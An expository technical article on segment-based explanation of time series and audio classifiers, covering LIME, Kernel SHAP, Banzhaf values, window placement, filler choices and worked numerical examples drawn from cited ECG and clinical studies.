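# Segment-based explanations of time series and audio classifiers

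## How an explainer turns a signal into parts it can switch off

Segment-based explanation is a way to find which parts of a signal led a machine learning model to a particular prediction. The signal may be a heartbeat trace, a machine's sensor readings or a spoken word. An explainer, the program that produces the explanation, divides the signal into segments, which are groups of values that it switches on or off together. It switches off some of the segments by replacing them with filler, runs the model on the altered signal and records how much the output changes. After many trials, it scores each segment by its effect on the prediction.

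The best-known explainers of this kind are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both explain one prediction at a time and treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on text, where an obvious part is a word, and on images, where it is a patch of similar pixels. Signals rarely have such obvious parts, so someone has to decide where each part begins and ends, and what to replace it with when it is switched off.

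### What the models take in and put out

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as the voltage between two electrodes on a patient's chest. Each measurement is called a sample, and a series of $T$ samples is written $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$. Some series have several channels. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, often has one channel for each electrode position on the body.

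*Explanation Space* (2024) defines a time series classifier as a model that takes in such a series and outputs a probability for each of a fixed number of classes. The model can be a convolutional network, a recurrent network or a transformer, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*. An explainer usually deals with one class at a time. If a classifier gives a heartbeat a probability of 0.9 for "abnormal" and 0.1 for "normal", an explainer for the "abnormal" class tries to explain the 0.9. Below, $f(x)$ stands for the probability of the class being explained.

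Audio classifiers do the same with sound. A digital recording is a very long time series, commonly with 16,000 samples per second for speech. Some classifiers take this waveform as input, while many others take a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's energy by time and frequency. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, uses a Fourier transform to measure each frame's energy at each frequency, and places the results side by side. Time runs along one axis, frequency runs along the other, and brightness shows energy. A sustained vowel appears as a stack of horizontal bands and a click as a vertical line.

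People can read some of these inputs by eye but not others. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cardiologist recognises clinically meaningful shapes in an ECG, but nobody can see which digit was spoken by looking at its waveform.

### Why single samples make poor units

The simplest plan is to give every sample its own score, as Luo, Taleban and colleagues (2025) did in *Multi-Level Explainable AI for ECG-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection*. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ECG recordings that last 30 to 60 seconds at 300 samples per second, so even the shortest has 9,000 samples. LIME and SHAP highlighted hundreds of separate points across a 30-second strip, whereas cardiologists diagnose by looking for a missing P wave (the small bump before the main spike of a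 beat) and uneven spacing between beats. Luo and colleagues therefore added up the scores within each interval from one main spike to the next, which made the picture readable. The scores still come from disturbing individual samples, however, so adding them up afterwards is not the same as switching off the whole interval.

Disturbing individual samples works poorly because neighbouring samples in a smooth signal are nearly redundant. Suppose the explainer replaces only sample 500. If the new value is close to the old one, the model loses almost no information and the score is near zero, however important that moment of the recording is. If the new value is far from the old one, the altered signal has a one-sample spike that no real heart produces, and the score reflects the model's response to the spike. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) similarly objects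 that the random noise standard LIME adds to its inputs can break autocorrelation, the dependence of each value on earlier ones. Grouping samples into segments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the filler still meets the original signal at each segment's two edges.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact calculation behind SHAP requires the model's output for every possible combination of present and absent units, which is $2^d$ combinations for $d$ units. Ten segments require 1,024 runs of the model, while 9,000 separate samples require a number of runs with more than 2,700 digits. Practical versions of SHAP estimate the scores from a small share of the combinations, but having fewer units still makes this much easier. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025)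 cites earlier work in which grouping consecutive time points cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude.

### One heartbeat, step by step

In *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, Neves, Folgado and colleagues applied the whole procedure to single heartbeats. Their recordings come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which holds half-hour ECG excerpts from 47 people. One of their classifiers is a convolutional network that separates ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker, from the rest.

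The explainer first cuts the beat into equal-length windows, 24 samples each in this study. A beat of 240 samples, for example, would give ten segments. The explainer then draws masks, which are vectors of ones and zeros with one entry per segment, where one means "keep" and zero means "remove". For example, the mask $(1,1,0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1)$ removes the third and seventh segments. Neves and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each beat.

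To switch off a segment, the explainer fills it with values from a replacement signal, because most models accept neither inputs of varying length nor empty values, as Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) point out in *timeXplain*. Neves and colleagues compared three fillers: zeros, an average level from the training beats, and the original values with random noise added.

Next, the classifier returns a probability for each altered copy. The explainer pairs each copy's mask with its probability and fits a surrogate model to these pairs. The surrogate is a simple model that imitates the classifier on altered copies of this one beat. It is usually linear, with one weight per segment. If the probability of "ectopic" tends to fall whenever the fifth segment is missing, the fifth weight is positive. Finally, software colours all 24 samples of each segment according to that segment's weight.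 A positive weight means the segment pushed the prediction towards the class, and a negative weight means it pushed the prediction away.

The coloured trace is only as good as the surrogate's fit, which one can check, but not from the colours alone. For the convolutional network on the raw beats, Neves and colleagues report an average $R^2$ (the share of variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces) between 0.57 and 0.66, depending on the filler. The surrogate therefore failed to reproduce a third or more of the variation. For their other classifier, which labels a beat by its five most similar training beats, the average was about 0.6 with the zero and mean fillers but only 0.27 with noise.

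### LIME's objective and the Shapley value

The steps above need little notation. Let the signal have $d$ segments, and let $\kappa(t)$ be the number of the segment that sample $t$ belongs to. Let $z \in \{0,1\}^d$ be a mask and $r$ the replacement signal. Mujkanovic and colleagues write the altered copy as $h_x(z)$, with values

$$h_x(z)_t = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if } z_{\kappa(t)} = 1 \\ r_t & \text{if } z_{\kappa(t)} = 0 \end{cases}$$

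A mask of all ones gives back the original signal, and a mask of all zeros gives only the replacement signal. This form suits segments in time. For segments such as frequency bands, $h_x$ has to act on the signal's frequencies instead.

LIME picks the linear surrogate $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k z_k$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z \in Z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $Z$ is the set of masks drawn at random. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one altered copy. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, which keeps down the number of segments with a non-zero weight. The factor $\pi(z)$ is the proximity weighting: copies that resemble the original count for more, because the surrogate only has to hold near the signal under explanation. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, give the usual form as

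$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1}, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the mask of all ones, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With ordinary Euclidean distance, $D^2$ is simply the number of removed segments. If $\sigma^2 = 2$, a copy with one segment missing has a weight of about 0.61 and a copy with five missing has about 0.08. Nothing in the method fixes $\sigma$, and Neves and colleagues, citing earlier studies, regard its value as critical.

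SHAP starts from game theory. The segments are players who join a team one after another, and the model's output is the team's winnings. For a set $S$ of kept segments, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only those segments are present, that is, $f(h_x(z))$ for the mask with ones at the members of $S$. The Shapley value of segment $k$ is its average contribution over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,d\} \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

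The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $k$. Suppose there are two segments, A and B, and the probability of "abnormal" is 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. B adds 0.4 or 0.3, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the probability with both segments and the probability with neither.

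Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods are closer than they look. LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the penalty and uses a different weighting,

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of kept segments. This version is Kernel SHAP. With ten segments, a mask that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, and so does a mask that keeps only one, while a mask that keeps five has about 0.0014. LIME gives nearly empty masks the least weight of all, so the two explainers can rank segments differently even when they work from the same altered copies.

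Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among explanations that add up one score per unit, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, absent units score zero, and a unit's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. This result is sometimes given as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it holds for a given $h_x$. Cutting the signal elsewhere or filling the gaps differently gives another set of Shapley values, which is also the only one to satisfy the conditions for that choice. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the kept values, and replacing that expectation with the output for a single average filler assumes that the inputs are independent of each other and that the model is linear. Samples of a signal are almost never independent, and people use explainers because their models are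 not linear.

### The two choices that remain

Defining $h_x$ means choosing where to cut the signal, $\kappa$, and what to fill in, $r$. Mujkanovic and colleagues observe that Kernel SHAP leaves this mapping to the user and that an unsuitable one can produce misleading explanations. Accepting a default is also a choice, and Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that default units may bring in implicit assumptions and weaken the explanation.

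Text is already divided into words, and deleting some of them leaves something close to ordinary input. The blog post *LIME* (2016) illustrates the method with "I hate this movie", which becomes "I hate movie" or "I this movie". An explainer can't shorten a signal in the same way. The input length is often fixed, and cutting a segment out of an ECG would change its rhythm, which may be what the classifier responds to.

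Greying out patches of a photograph works because neighbouring pixels of similar colour often belong to one object. This approach is harder to apply to signals. In a heartbeat, the main spike rises and falls within a fraction of a second, so grouping by similar value would break up a single event. A spectrogram is a picture, but one voice occupies many separate bands in it. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), who adapted LIME to forecasting in *TS-MULE*, add that fixed windows can split an important pattern in two, and that time series are hard to segment without domain knowledge. ECGs are a partial exception, because cardiologists already have names for the intervals and segments of a beat. *Explaining End-to-End ECG Automated Diagnosis Using Contextual Features* proposes using these intervals and segments as the units.

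Some evidence is not confined to any stretch of time. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch can explain the label. For sound, Peter and colleagues trained a classifier to tell female from male speakers saying "nine" and explained one recording of each with a method that traces relevance back through the network's layers. The relevant points were scattered over the peaks of the waveform, but on the frequency axis they clustered around the typical pitch of the speaker's sex, 165 to 255 Hz for women and 90 to 155 Hz for men. Two recordings are too few to generalize from, but dividing the signal by time alone would have been a poor choice for this task.

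A grey patch in an image or a missing word in a text is recognisable as an absence, but filler in a signal may not be, because zero may be a meaningful value and a flat stretch may itself be the evidence. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain two classifiers on a recording of an actor's hand movement, where the correct class is drawing a gun. One classifier's prediction depends mostly on the draw itself, and the other's mostly on the absence of a dip when the actor lowers the arm. A flat filler at the same level as that later stretch would have left the recording almost unchanged there, so the segment that mattered most to the second classifier would have scored close to zero.

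## What a segment's score measures

LIME and the Shapley value both turn a model's outputs into scores, but neither makes it obvious what a particular score will be. For a linear model, one can work out the score by hand, which gives a short formula that contains both the cut and the filler.

### The score for a linear model

Suppose a model multiplies each sample by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, so that $f(x) = \sum_t a_t x_t$. In an altered copy, sample $t$ has the value $r_t + z_{\kappa(t)}(x_t - r_t)$. If $S_k$ is the set of samples in segment $k$, the output for a mask $z$ is

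$$f(h_x(z)) = \sum_t a_t r_t + \sum_{k=1}^{d} z_k \sum_{t \in S_k} a_t (x_t - r_t)$$

The first term is the output for the replacement signal alone and doesn't depend on the mask. Each segment then adds a fixed amount if it is present, regardless of which other segments are there. That amount is the segment's score:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{t \in S_k} a_t (x_t - r_t)$$

The Shapley value equals this amount because it averages a segment's contribution over all orders in which segments can be added, and here the contribution is the same in every order. LIME's regression gives the same number. A surrogate with these amounts as weights reproduces the output exactly for every mask, so least squares selects it whatever the proximity weighting. This requires a surrogate without a penalty term and enough different masks to determine all the weights, which takes at least $d + 1$.

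Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove the LIME half of this result but don't cover Shapley values. Their proof uses pixels in place of samples and patches of similar pixels in place of segments. They don't assume that a patch is connected, so the proof also applies to signals. It covers a version of LIME in which each patch is kept or removed with equal probability, the number of altered copies grows without limit, and the surrogate is fitted without a penalty. The default software uses a ridge penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, but Garreau and Mardaoui set it aside because it has little effect with 1,000 copies and about 100 patches.

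Limiting the number of non-zero weights has a larger effect. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) shows this for synthetic time series with a dominant sine wave. Each run of LIME selected a different subset of the wave's time steps, and the whole wave appeared only when 100 runs were combined. The formula above describes LIME without such a limit.

### A worked example with eight samples

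A model with coefficients $a = (0,0,2,-2,0,0,1,0)$ computes $2x_3 - 2x_4 + x_7$, which is 4 for the signal $x = (1,1,3,3,1,1,4,1)$. The table gives the scores for several ways of cutting the signal and several flat fillers.

| Filler | Segments | Non-zero scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | single samples | sample 3: 6; sample 4: −6; sample 7: 4 | sample 3 |
| 0 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | samples 7–8: 4 | samples 7–8 |
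| 0 | 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8 | samples 2–3: 6; samples 4–5: −6; samples 6–7: 4 | samples 2–3 |
| 3 | single samples | sample 7: 1 | sample 7 |
| 4 | single samples | sample 3: −2; sample 4: 2 | sample 4 |

Every row uses the same model and signal. When each segment is a single sample and the filler is zero, sample 3 ranks first. With windows of two samples, samples 3 and 4 share a segment, so their scores of 6 and −6 cancel and the last window ranks first. Shifting the windows by one sample puts samples 3 and 4 in separate segments again and restores the score of 6.

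None of these cuts is more correct than the others. The first two terms of the model measure the drop from sample 3 to sample 4, and this signal has no drop there, so a joint score of zero fairly describes what the pair contributes. Replacing sample 3 alone creates an artificial step, and the score of 6 measures the model's response to that step. The zero doesn't mean that the model ignores samples 3 and 4, because the model would respond to a signal that does drop between them.

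The scores depend just as much on the filler. A filler of 3 matches the signal at samples 3 and 4, so replacing them changes nothing and only sample 7 has a nonzero score. A filler of 4 gives sample 7 a score of zero and reverses the signs of the other two scores. A score therefore measures the effect of having the segment's values instead of the filler, and even a large coefficient contributes nothing where the signal equals the filler.

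By default, LIME for images replaces each patch with its average value. Deviations from a segment's average sum to zero within the segment, so if the model's coefficients are constant across the segment, the segment's score is exactly zero, however large the coefficients are. A classifier that responds to the average level of a window would therefore appear not to use the window. Moving a segment boundary also changes the replacement values, so the choice of segments and the choice of filler are no longer separate.

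A segment's score is a sum over its samples, so a longer segment can have a larger score simply because it contains more samples. When each sample needs its own score, Papadeas and colleagues divide the segment's score by its length, so that the samples' scores add up to the segment's.

There is also evidence of cancellation in trained networks. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, explained a classifier that predicts death from intensive-care records. They scored each data point with integrated gradients, which multiplies the point's difference from a baseline by the model's average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. Masking the 10% of points with the largest scores of either sign all at once left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. Masking the top 10% by signed score, which tended to push the output in the same direction, left only 85.5% unchanged. The mixed-sign points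 still mattered individually. When 50 points were removed one at a time, the sizes of the output changes added up to 0.34 for the mixed-sign points and 0.25 for points taken in signed order, though Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between positive and negative points can inflate this total. The experiment shows that removing points together can hide opposing effects, but not how often this happens inside a segment, because a segment groups neighbouring points and these were scattered through the record.

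### When one segment's effect depends on another

Linear models leave out interaction, where the effect of one segment depends on which others are present. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a recording contains at least one abnormal beat and 0 otherwise, and the recording has two such beats, A and B, in separate segments. Removing either beat alone doesn't change the output, because the other remains. An explainer that removes one segment at a time scores segment $k$ as $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{k\})$, where $D$ is the set of all segments (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*). It therefore gives both beats a score of zero, as if the model relied on neither.

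If beats A and B are in separate segments, and a classifier outputs 1 when either is kept and 0 when both are removed, the Shapley value gives each beat ½. Whichever beat is added first raises the output by 1, and the other doesn't change it. LIME gives the same scores if it weights all masks equally. The output averages 1 over the masks that keep A and ½ over those that remove it, and A's weight is the difference. If a wider window puts both beats in one segment, that segment gets 1.

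The agreement between the two methods ends at two beats. With equal weights and no penalty, LIME's weight for a segment is its Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{k\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits the proof to Hammer and Holzman. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every combination of the other segments, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the segments can be added. If any one of $m$ beats is enough to produce the prediction, a beat's Shapley value is $1/m$, but its Banzhaf value is only $1/2^{m-1}$, because it changes the prediction only when all the others are missing. With ten abnormal beats, the Shapley value is 0.1 and the Banzhaf value is about 0.002. A LIME plot of a recording full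 of abnormal beats could therefore appear to show nothing of interest.

The opposite case is a segment boundary that splits a pattern the model detects only when it is whole. Removing either half takes the output from 1 to 0, so removing segments one at a time gives each half a score of 1. The Shapley value and equally weighted LIME give each half ½. They also gave each of the two abnormal beats ½, so a reader can't tell from these scores whether the model needs both segments or either one alone would be enough.

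LIME's proximity weighting separates the two cases by an amount that depends on the weighting's width. With the exponential weighting described earlier and $\sigma^2 = 2$, each abnormal beat gets a score of about 0.38 and each half of the cut pattern about 0.62. Narrowing the neighbourhood to $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ changes these to 0.12 and 0.88, close to the scores from removing one segment at a time. For a linear model, the width made no difference.

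Garreau and Mardaoui work out the general case for a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright enough. When the shape lies across $p$ patches and the neighbourhood is wide, each patch gets a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The total therefore shrinks as $p$ grows, although they describe this as an even division of the importance. With four patches, the scores are ⅛ each and sum to ½, whereas the Shapley values are ¼ each and sum to 1. How much of the shape falls in each patch doesn't matter, so a boundary that clips the last few samples of a pattern lowers the scores as much as one that cuts it in the middle.

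Splitting a pattern across segments can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to its output for a complete pattern and 0.3 for an unrelated click. If each lies in a single segment, the pattern scores 0.7 and the click 0.3. If shorter windows cut the pattern into three, each piece has a Shapley value of about 0.23 and an equally weighted LIME score of about 0.18, so the click ranks first with its score of 0.3.

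Adding up the scores of short segments doesn't generally give the same result as scoring them together as one group, as Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) show in *groupShapley*. They prove that the two agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. The independence condition comes from their way of averaging over absent values. If a fixed signal replaces the absent values instead, a version that *Why Groups Matter* (2024) calls Baseline Shapley, the additive form is enough.

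Banzhaf values have a weaker guarantee, which Covert and colleagues call 2-efficiency. When two segments merge, the new segment's value is the sum of the old ones, but the values of other segments can change. If the classifier needs a pattern that spans three segments, each has a Banzhaf value of ¼. Merging two of them gives the merged segment a value of ½, but it also raises the third segment's value to ½, although neither that segment's boundaries nor its filler has changed.

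Segments can also be formed by grouping variables that interact. *Shapley Sets* (2023) groups variables that interact in the model and gives each group its whole joint effect. This would keep a needed pattern in one segment and put redundant beats together. In a deep network, though, nearly all variables may interact to some degree, in which case a strict version would put the whole signal in one segment.

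This kind of redundancy occurs in trained models. *A Robust Interpretable Deep Learning Classifier for Heart Anomaly Detection Without Segmentation* describes a 2020 heart-sound classifier that still labelled a normal recording correctly after the researchers masked features at the first heart sound, because features elsewhere in the beat also supported the decision.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, tested networks that estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from 32-frame ultrasound clips. Only the two frames where the ventricle is fullest and emptiest define this quantity. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in those two frames, one network's estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than the 0.0182 for a control area of equal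 size elsewhere in the picture. When they replaced it in all 32 frames, the estimate moved twice as far as in the control. They conclude that the network had recovered the answer from the other 30 frames when only two were changed. An explanation based on replacing the ventricle in those two frames alone would have wrongly shown it to be irrelevant.

A direct way to find redundancy is to remove the suspected duplicates separately and then together. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) does this for documents by covering a passage, its copies elsewhere, or all of them. Testing two beats this way requires three altered versions of the signal, one without the first beat, one without the second, and one without both.

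### Drawing masks at random or trying them all

Ten segments have only 1,024 possible masks, so an explainer can try them all. If the replacement signal is fixed and the model is deterministic, each mask always gives the same output and needs only one query. The explainer can then use these outputs to calculate exact Shapley values, and LIME's weights for any proximity weighting or penalty, without sampling noise.

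Random drawing can waste queries when there are only ten segments. A thousand masks drawn with even odds for each segment would include only about 640 different ones, and the other 360 or so queries would repeat earlier ones. Querying all 1,024 possible masks would take only 2.4% more queries. This quickly becomes impractical as segments get shorter and more numerous. Twenty segments have just over a million masks and 30 have more than a billion, so explainers have to draw at random and accept some variation between runs.

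How much the scores vary between runs depends on the model. For a linear model they don't vary, because any set of masks that gives the surrogate a unique fit recovers the exact weights, and a single order of joining gives the exact Shapley values. So if the filler is fixed and the surrogate has no penalty, scores that change from run to run are a sign of interaction between segments. In the example of two abnormal beats, each random order gives beat A a score of either 1 or 0. The average over 25 orders has a standard error of 0.1, and halving that error takes 100 orders.

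Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights converge as the number of copies grows, but their guarantee is of little use for choosing that number. The number of copies sufficient for the guarantee contains the factor $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width of the neighbourhood. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is more than $10^{27}$. LIME does not actually need as many copies as the guarantee specifies.

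Enumerating every mask doesn't remove the randomness introduced by the filler. If the explainer fills gaps with noise or with stretches of randomly chosen recordings, the same mask can produce many outputs, and the explainer has to average over them. Using a fixed set of background recordings makes the calculation exact again but takes more queries. Papadeas and colleagues used a single background signal, either all zeros or the training average, because the computation SHAP needs rises in proportion to the number of background signals. Ten segments and 100 backgrounds would take 102,400 queries.

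### From the toy models to real networks

For any model and any fixed replacement signal $r$, a segment that already equals its replacement has a Shapley value of zero, and the Shapley values of all segments sum to $f(x) - f(r)$. Dividing the input $x$ into more segments therefore redistributes the same total.

Four results depend on the output being linear in the mask: the exact formula, the agreement between LIME and Shapley values, the irrelevance of LIME's neighbourhood width and the absence of sampling noise. A probability usually isn't linear in the mask, even when the rest of the model is. Suppose a logistic classifier starts at log-odds of −3 with the filler alone, and each of two segments adds 5. The probability is 0.05 with neither segment, 0.88 with one and 0.999 with both. The first segment added raises the probability by 0.83 and the second by only 0.12, so they look redundant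 even though the model adds their contributions to the log-odds. An explainer applied to the log-odds gives each segment 5, whichever is added first.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the linear formula on nonlinear models. They replaced the coefficient $a_t$ with the network's average gradient between filler and input, which turns the formula into a sum of integrated gradients over each patch. They then compared the five highest-scoring patches with LIME's five, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large image classifiers, where the lists typically shared two or three of their five patches. Randomly chosen lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. For large networks, the formula therefore roughly predicts which patches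 LIME will score highest, but the scores themselves differed considerably. The formula fails for random forests because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. All these tests used images, and the figures may be different for networks trained on signals.

The fractions in the examples, ½ for a beat or ¼ for a piece of a pattern, apply to models that output only 0 or 1. Real networks have graded outputs, so a damaged pattern may keep part of its effect and a second abnormal beat may still add a little. Neves and colleagues' heartbeat network gives some idea of how far from linear a real case can be. Its surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.57 to 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 of an equally weighted linear fit to either two-segment example, the redundant beats or the cut pattern. LIME's penalty may account for part of that shortfall.

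Two measurements per segment can reveal interactions in a particular signal. In a model that is linear in the mask, removing a segment from the full signal changes the output by the same amount as adding it to a signal made only of filler. For the redundant beats these two changes are 0 and 1, and for the halves of a needed pattern they are 1 and 0. Measuring both changes for ten segments takes 22 queries. If the changes differ, the segment interacts with others, but equal changes don't rule out interaction because interactions can cancel.

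## Fixed and sliding time windows

The simplest way to divide a time series is to cut it into equal-length windows without looking at the signal. Neves and colleagues, for example, divided a heartbeat into 24-sample windows. Papadeas and colleagues compared this method with seven others and describe it as simple and popular.

### Choosing a window length

The user sets either the window length $\ell$ or the number of segments $d$. For a series of $T$ samples, $d = T/\ell$, rounded up. If $T$ doesn't divide evenly, some explainers make the last window shorter, and others make window lengths differ by at most one sample.

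Shorter windows locate an event more precisely, but halving the window length squares the number of queries needed to try every mask. Sampling masks at random reduces the number of queries, but Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that a surrogate with many segments and few masks will fit noise.

A long window may contain several separate peaks, which then share one score. Any choice of window assumes that neighbouring samples affect the prediction in similar ways, which Mujkanovic and colleagues call temporal coherence. Readers can't confirm this assumption from the finished explanation, because every sample in a window gets the same colour whether the model responds to all of them or only a few.

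Window boundaries can also cut an event in two. If an event lasts $m$ samples, no longer than the window length $\ell$, and can start anywhere, a boundary cuts it in $m-1$ of the $\ell$ possible positions. For a 10-sample event and 24-sample windows, that is 9 positions in 24, or 38%. The event's score is then spread over two windows, and if the model needs the whole event, both scores can be misleading in the ways described earlier. Doubling the window length halves the chance of a cut, but an uncut event then shares its score with 38 unrelated samples instead of 14.

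Averaging over many recordings may not remove errors caused by window boundaries. If software centres every heartbeat on its main spike, the same boundary cuts the same wave in every beat, and the resulting error looks like a consistent finding. A simple check is to shift all the boundaries by half a window and rerun the explainer. If the ranking changes, it depended on where the boundaries fell.

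### LIME with fixed windows

Guillemé, Masson and colleagues introduced LEFTIST, one of the first adaptations of LIME to time series, in *Agnostic Local Explanation for Time Series Classification* (2019). LEFTIST fixes the length and position of its segments in advance. The version in the public TSInterpret library, documented in *LEFTIST*, uses ten equal segments and 1,000 altered copies by default, nearly enough to try all 1,024 possible masks.

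Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) describe in *TSHAP* how LEFTIST can fill a gap with a constant, by interpolation, or with values from another series. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, Guillemé's experiments suggested that values from another series gave explanations at least as faithful to the model as constants did, and often more so. Guillemé and colleagues also ran a user study, which suggested that people could understand the explanations, but it did not test whether the explanations were right about the model.

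Neves and colleagues focused more on the order of the samples. LIME and SHAP treat their units as independent, so their explanations don't reflect whether the trace is rising or falling. Neves and colleagues proposed using the signal's derivative, its rate of change from one sample to the next, alongside the raw signal. They tested the explanations on the MIT-BIH heartbeats by comparing the highlighted stretches with stretches taken from an interpretable model, using the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union. They concluded that adding the derivative made the explanations reflect dependence between samples. One weakness of the test is that two models can classify the same beat correctly from different parts of it, so a faithful explanation of one may overlap little with the other.

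Mujkanovic and colleagues used Kernel SHAP instead of LIME's weighting. They set the number of slices, their word for windows, to one fifth of the series length, up to 30. Each slice therefore has at least five samples, and any series of 150 samples or more has 30 slices. They drew 1,000 masks in each run, about one in a million of the masks possible with 30 slices.

They used these scores to compare eight classifiers on 33 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series problems, though one slow classifier ran on only ten. For five series in each dataset, they correlated the slice scores of every pair of classifiers. Most median correlations were below 0.40, and the highest was 0.56. Surprisingly, one pair that reached it combined a classifier that uses intervals in time with one that uses only frequencies.

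The two classifiers may respond to similar evidence, but there is another possible reason. Removing a spike from a signal also changes its frequencies, so a frequency-based classifier reacts and the slice containing the spike gets a high score. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe this as an artefact of using time slices to explain a model that doesn't operate in the time domain. The experiment can't separate the two possibilities because it only compares scores with each other, without an independent record of what either classifier used.

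In *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio consider LEFTIST and the heartbeat method limited by their window sizes. Their own method also replaces stretches of the signal to make altered copies, but it fits the surrogate to events found in those copies, such as rises, falls, peaks and troughs. Each score therefore applies to a type of event, and the explanation contains no window boundaries.

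### WindowSHAP's three ways to place windows

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues kept windows as the units in *WindowSHAP* and varied how they placed them. Their data were clinical records with many variables, but the three algorithms are easiest to follow with one variable.

Stationary WindowSHAP, the basic version, cuts the series into windows of equal length, estimates their Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, and divides each window's value equally among its samples.

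Sliding WindowSHAP is meant for events near a window boundary. It places one window at the start of the series and treats everything outside it as a second segment. It scores both segments, records the window's score, moves the window by a fixed number of samples called the stride, and repeats. If the stride is shorter than the window, successive windows overlap, so an event cut by the edge of one window may lie entirely inside the next. Each window's score is divided equally among its $\ell$ samples, and a sample covered by two windows with scores $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ gets the average of its two shares, $(\phi_2+\phi_3)/(2\ell)$.

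Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole series as one window. If the window's Shapley value exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the algorithm splits it in half and scores the halves. It continues until no window exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit. Stretches with low Shapley values stay in long windows, so the algorithm concentrates its queries on the stretches that seem important.

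The dynamic version can miss opposing effects, however. In the eight-sample model from the previous section, with zero as the filler, samples 3, 4 and 7 contribute 6, −6 and 4, so the whole series scores 4. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm splits the series into samples 1–4, which score 0, and samples 5–8, which score 4. It then finds sample 7 but never splits the first half, where the two largest contributions cancel. The published pseudocode also compares the signed score with the threshold, so a window with a strongly negative score for the class would stay whole too.

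Nayebi and colleagues regard cancellation as an advantage because they think neighbouring values of nearly equal size and opposite sign show that the window is truly insignificant. As with samples 3 and 4, the insignificance applies only to the window's joint effect on this prediction.

They tested all three versions on recurrent networks trained with two sets of brain-injury records and one set of intensive-care records, explaining the predictions for 50 patients or recordings from each. They altered the highest-scored points and measured how much the network's error grew. On the high-resolution brain-injury data, the error grew more than twice as much as with the baseline explainers. The differences were smaller on the other two datasets, and Kernel SHAP without windows scored slightly better on one of the two measures for the intensive-care records.

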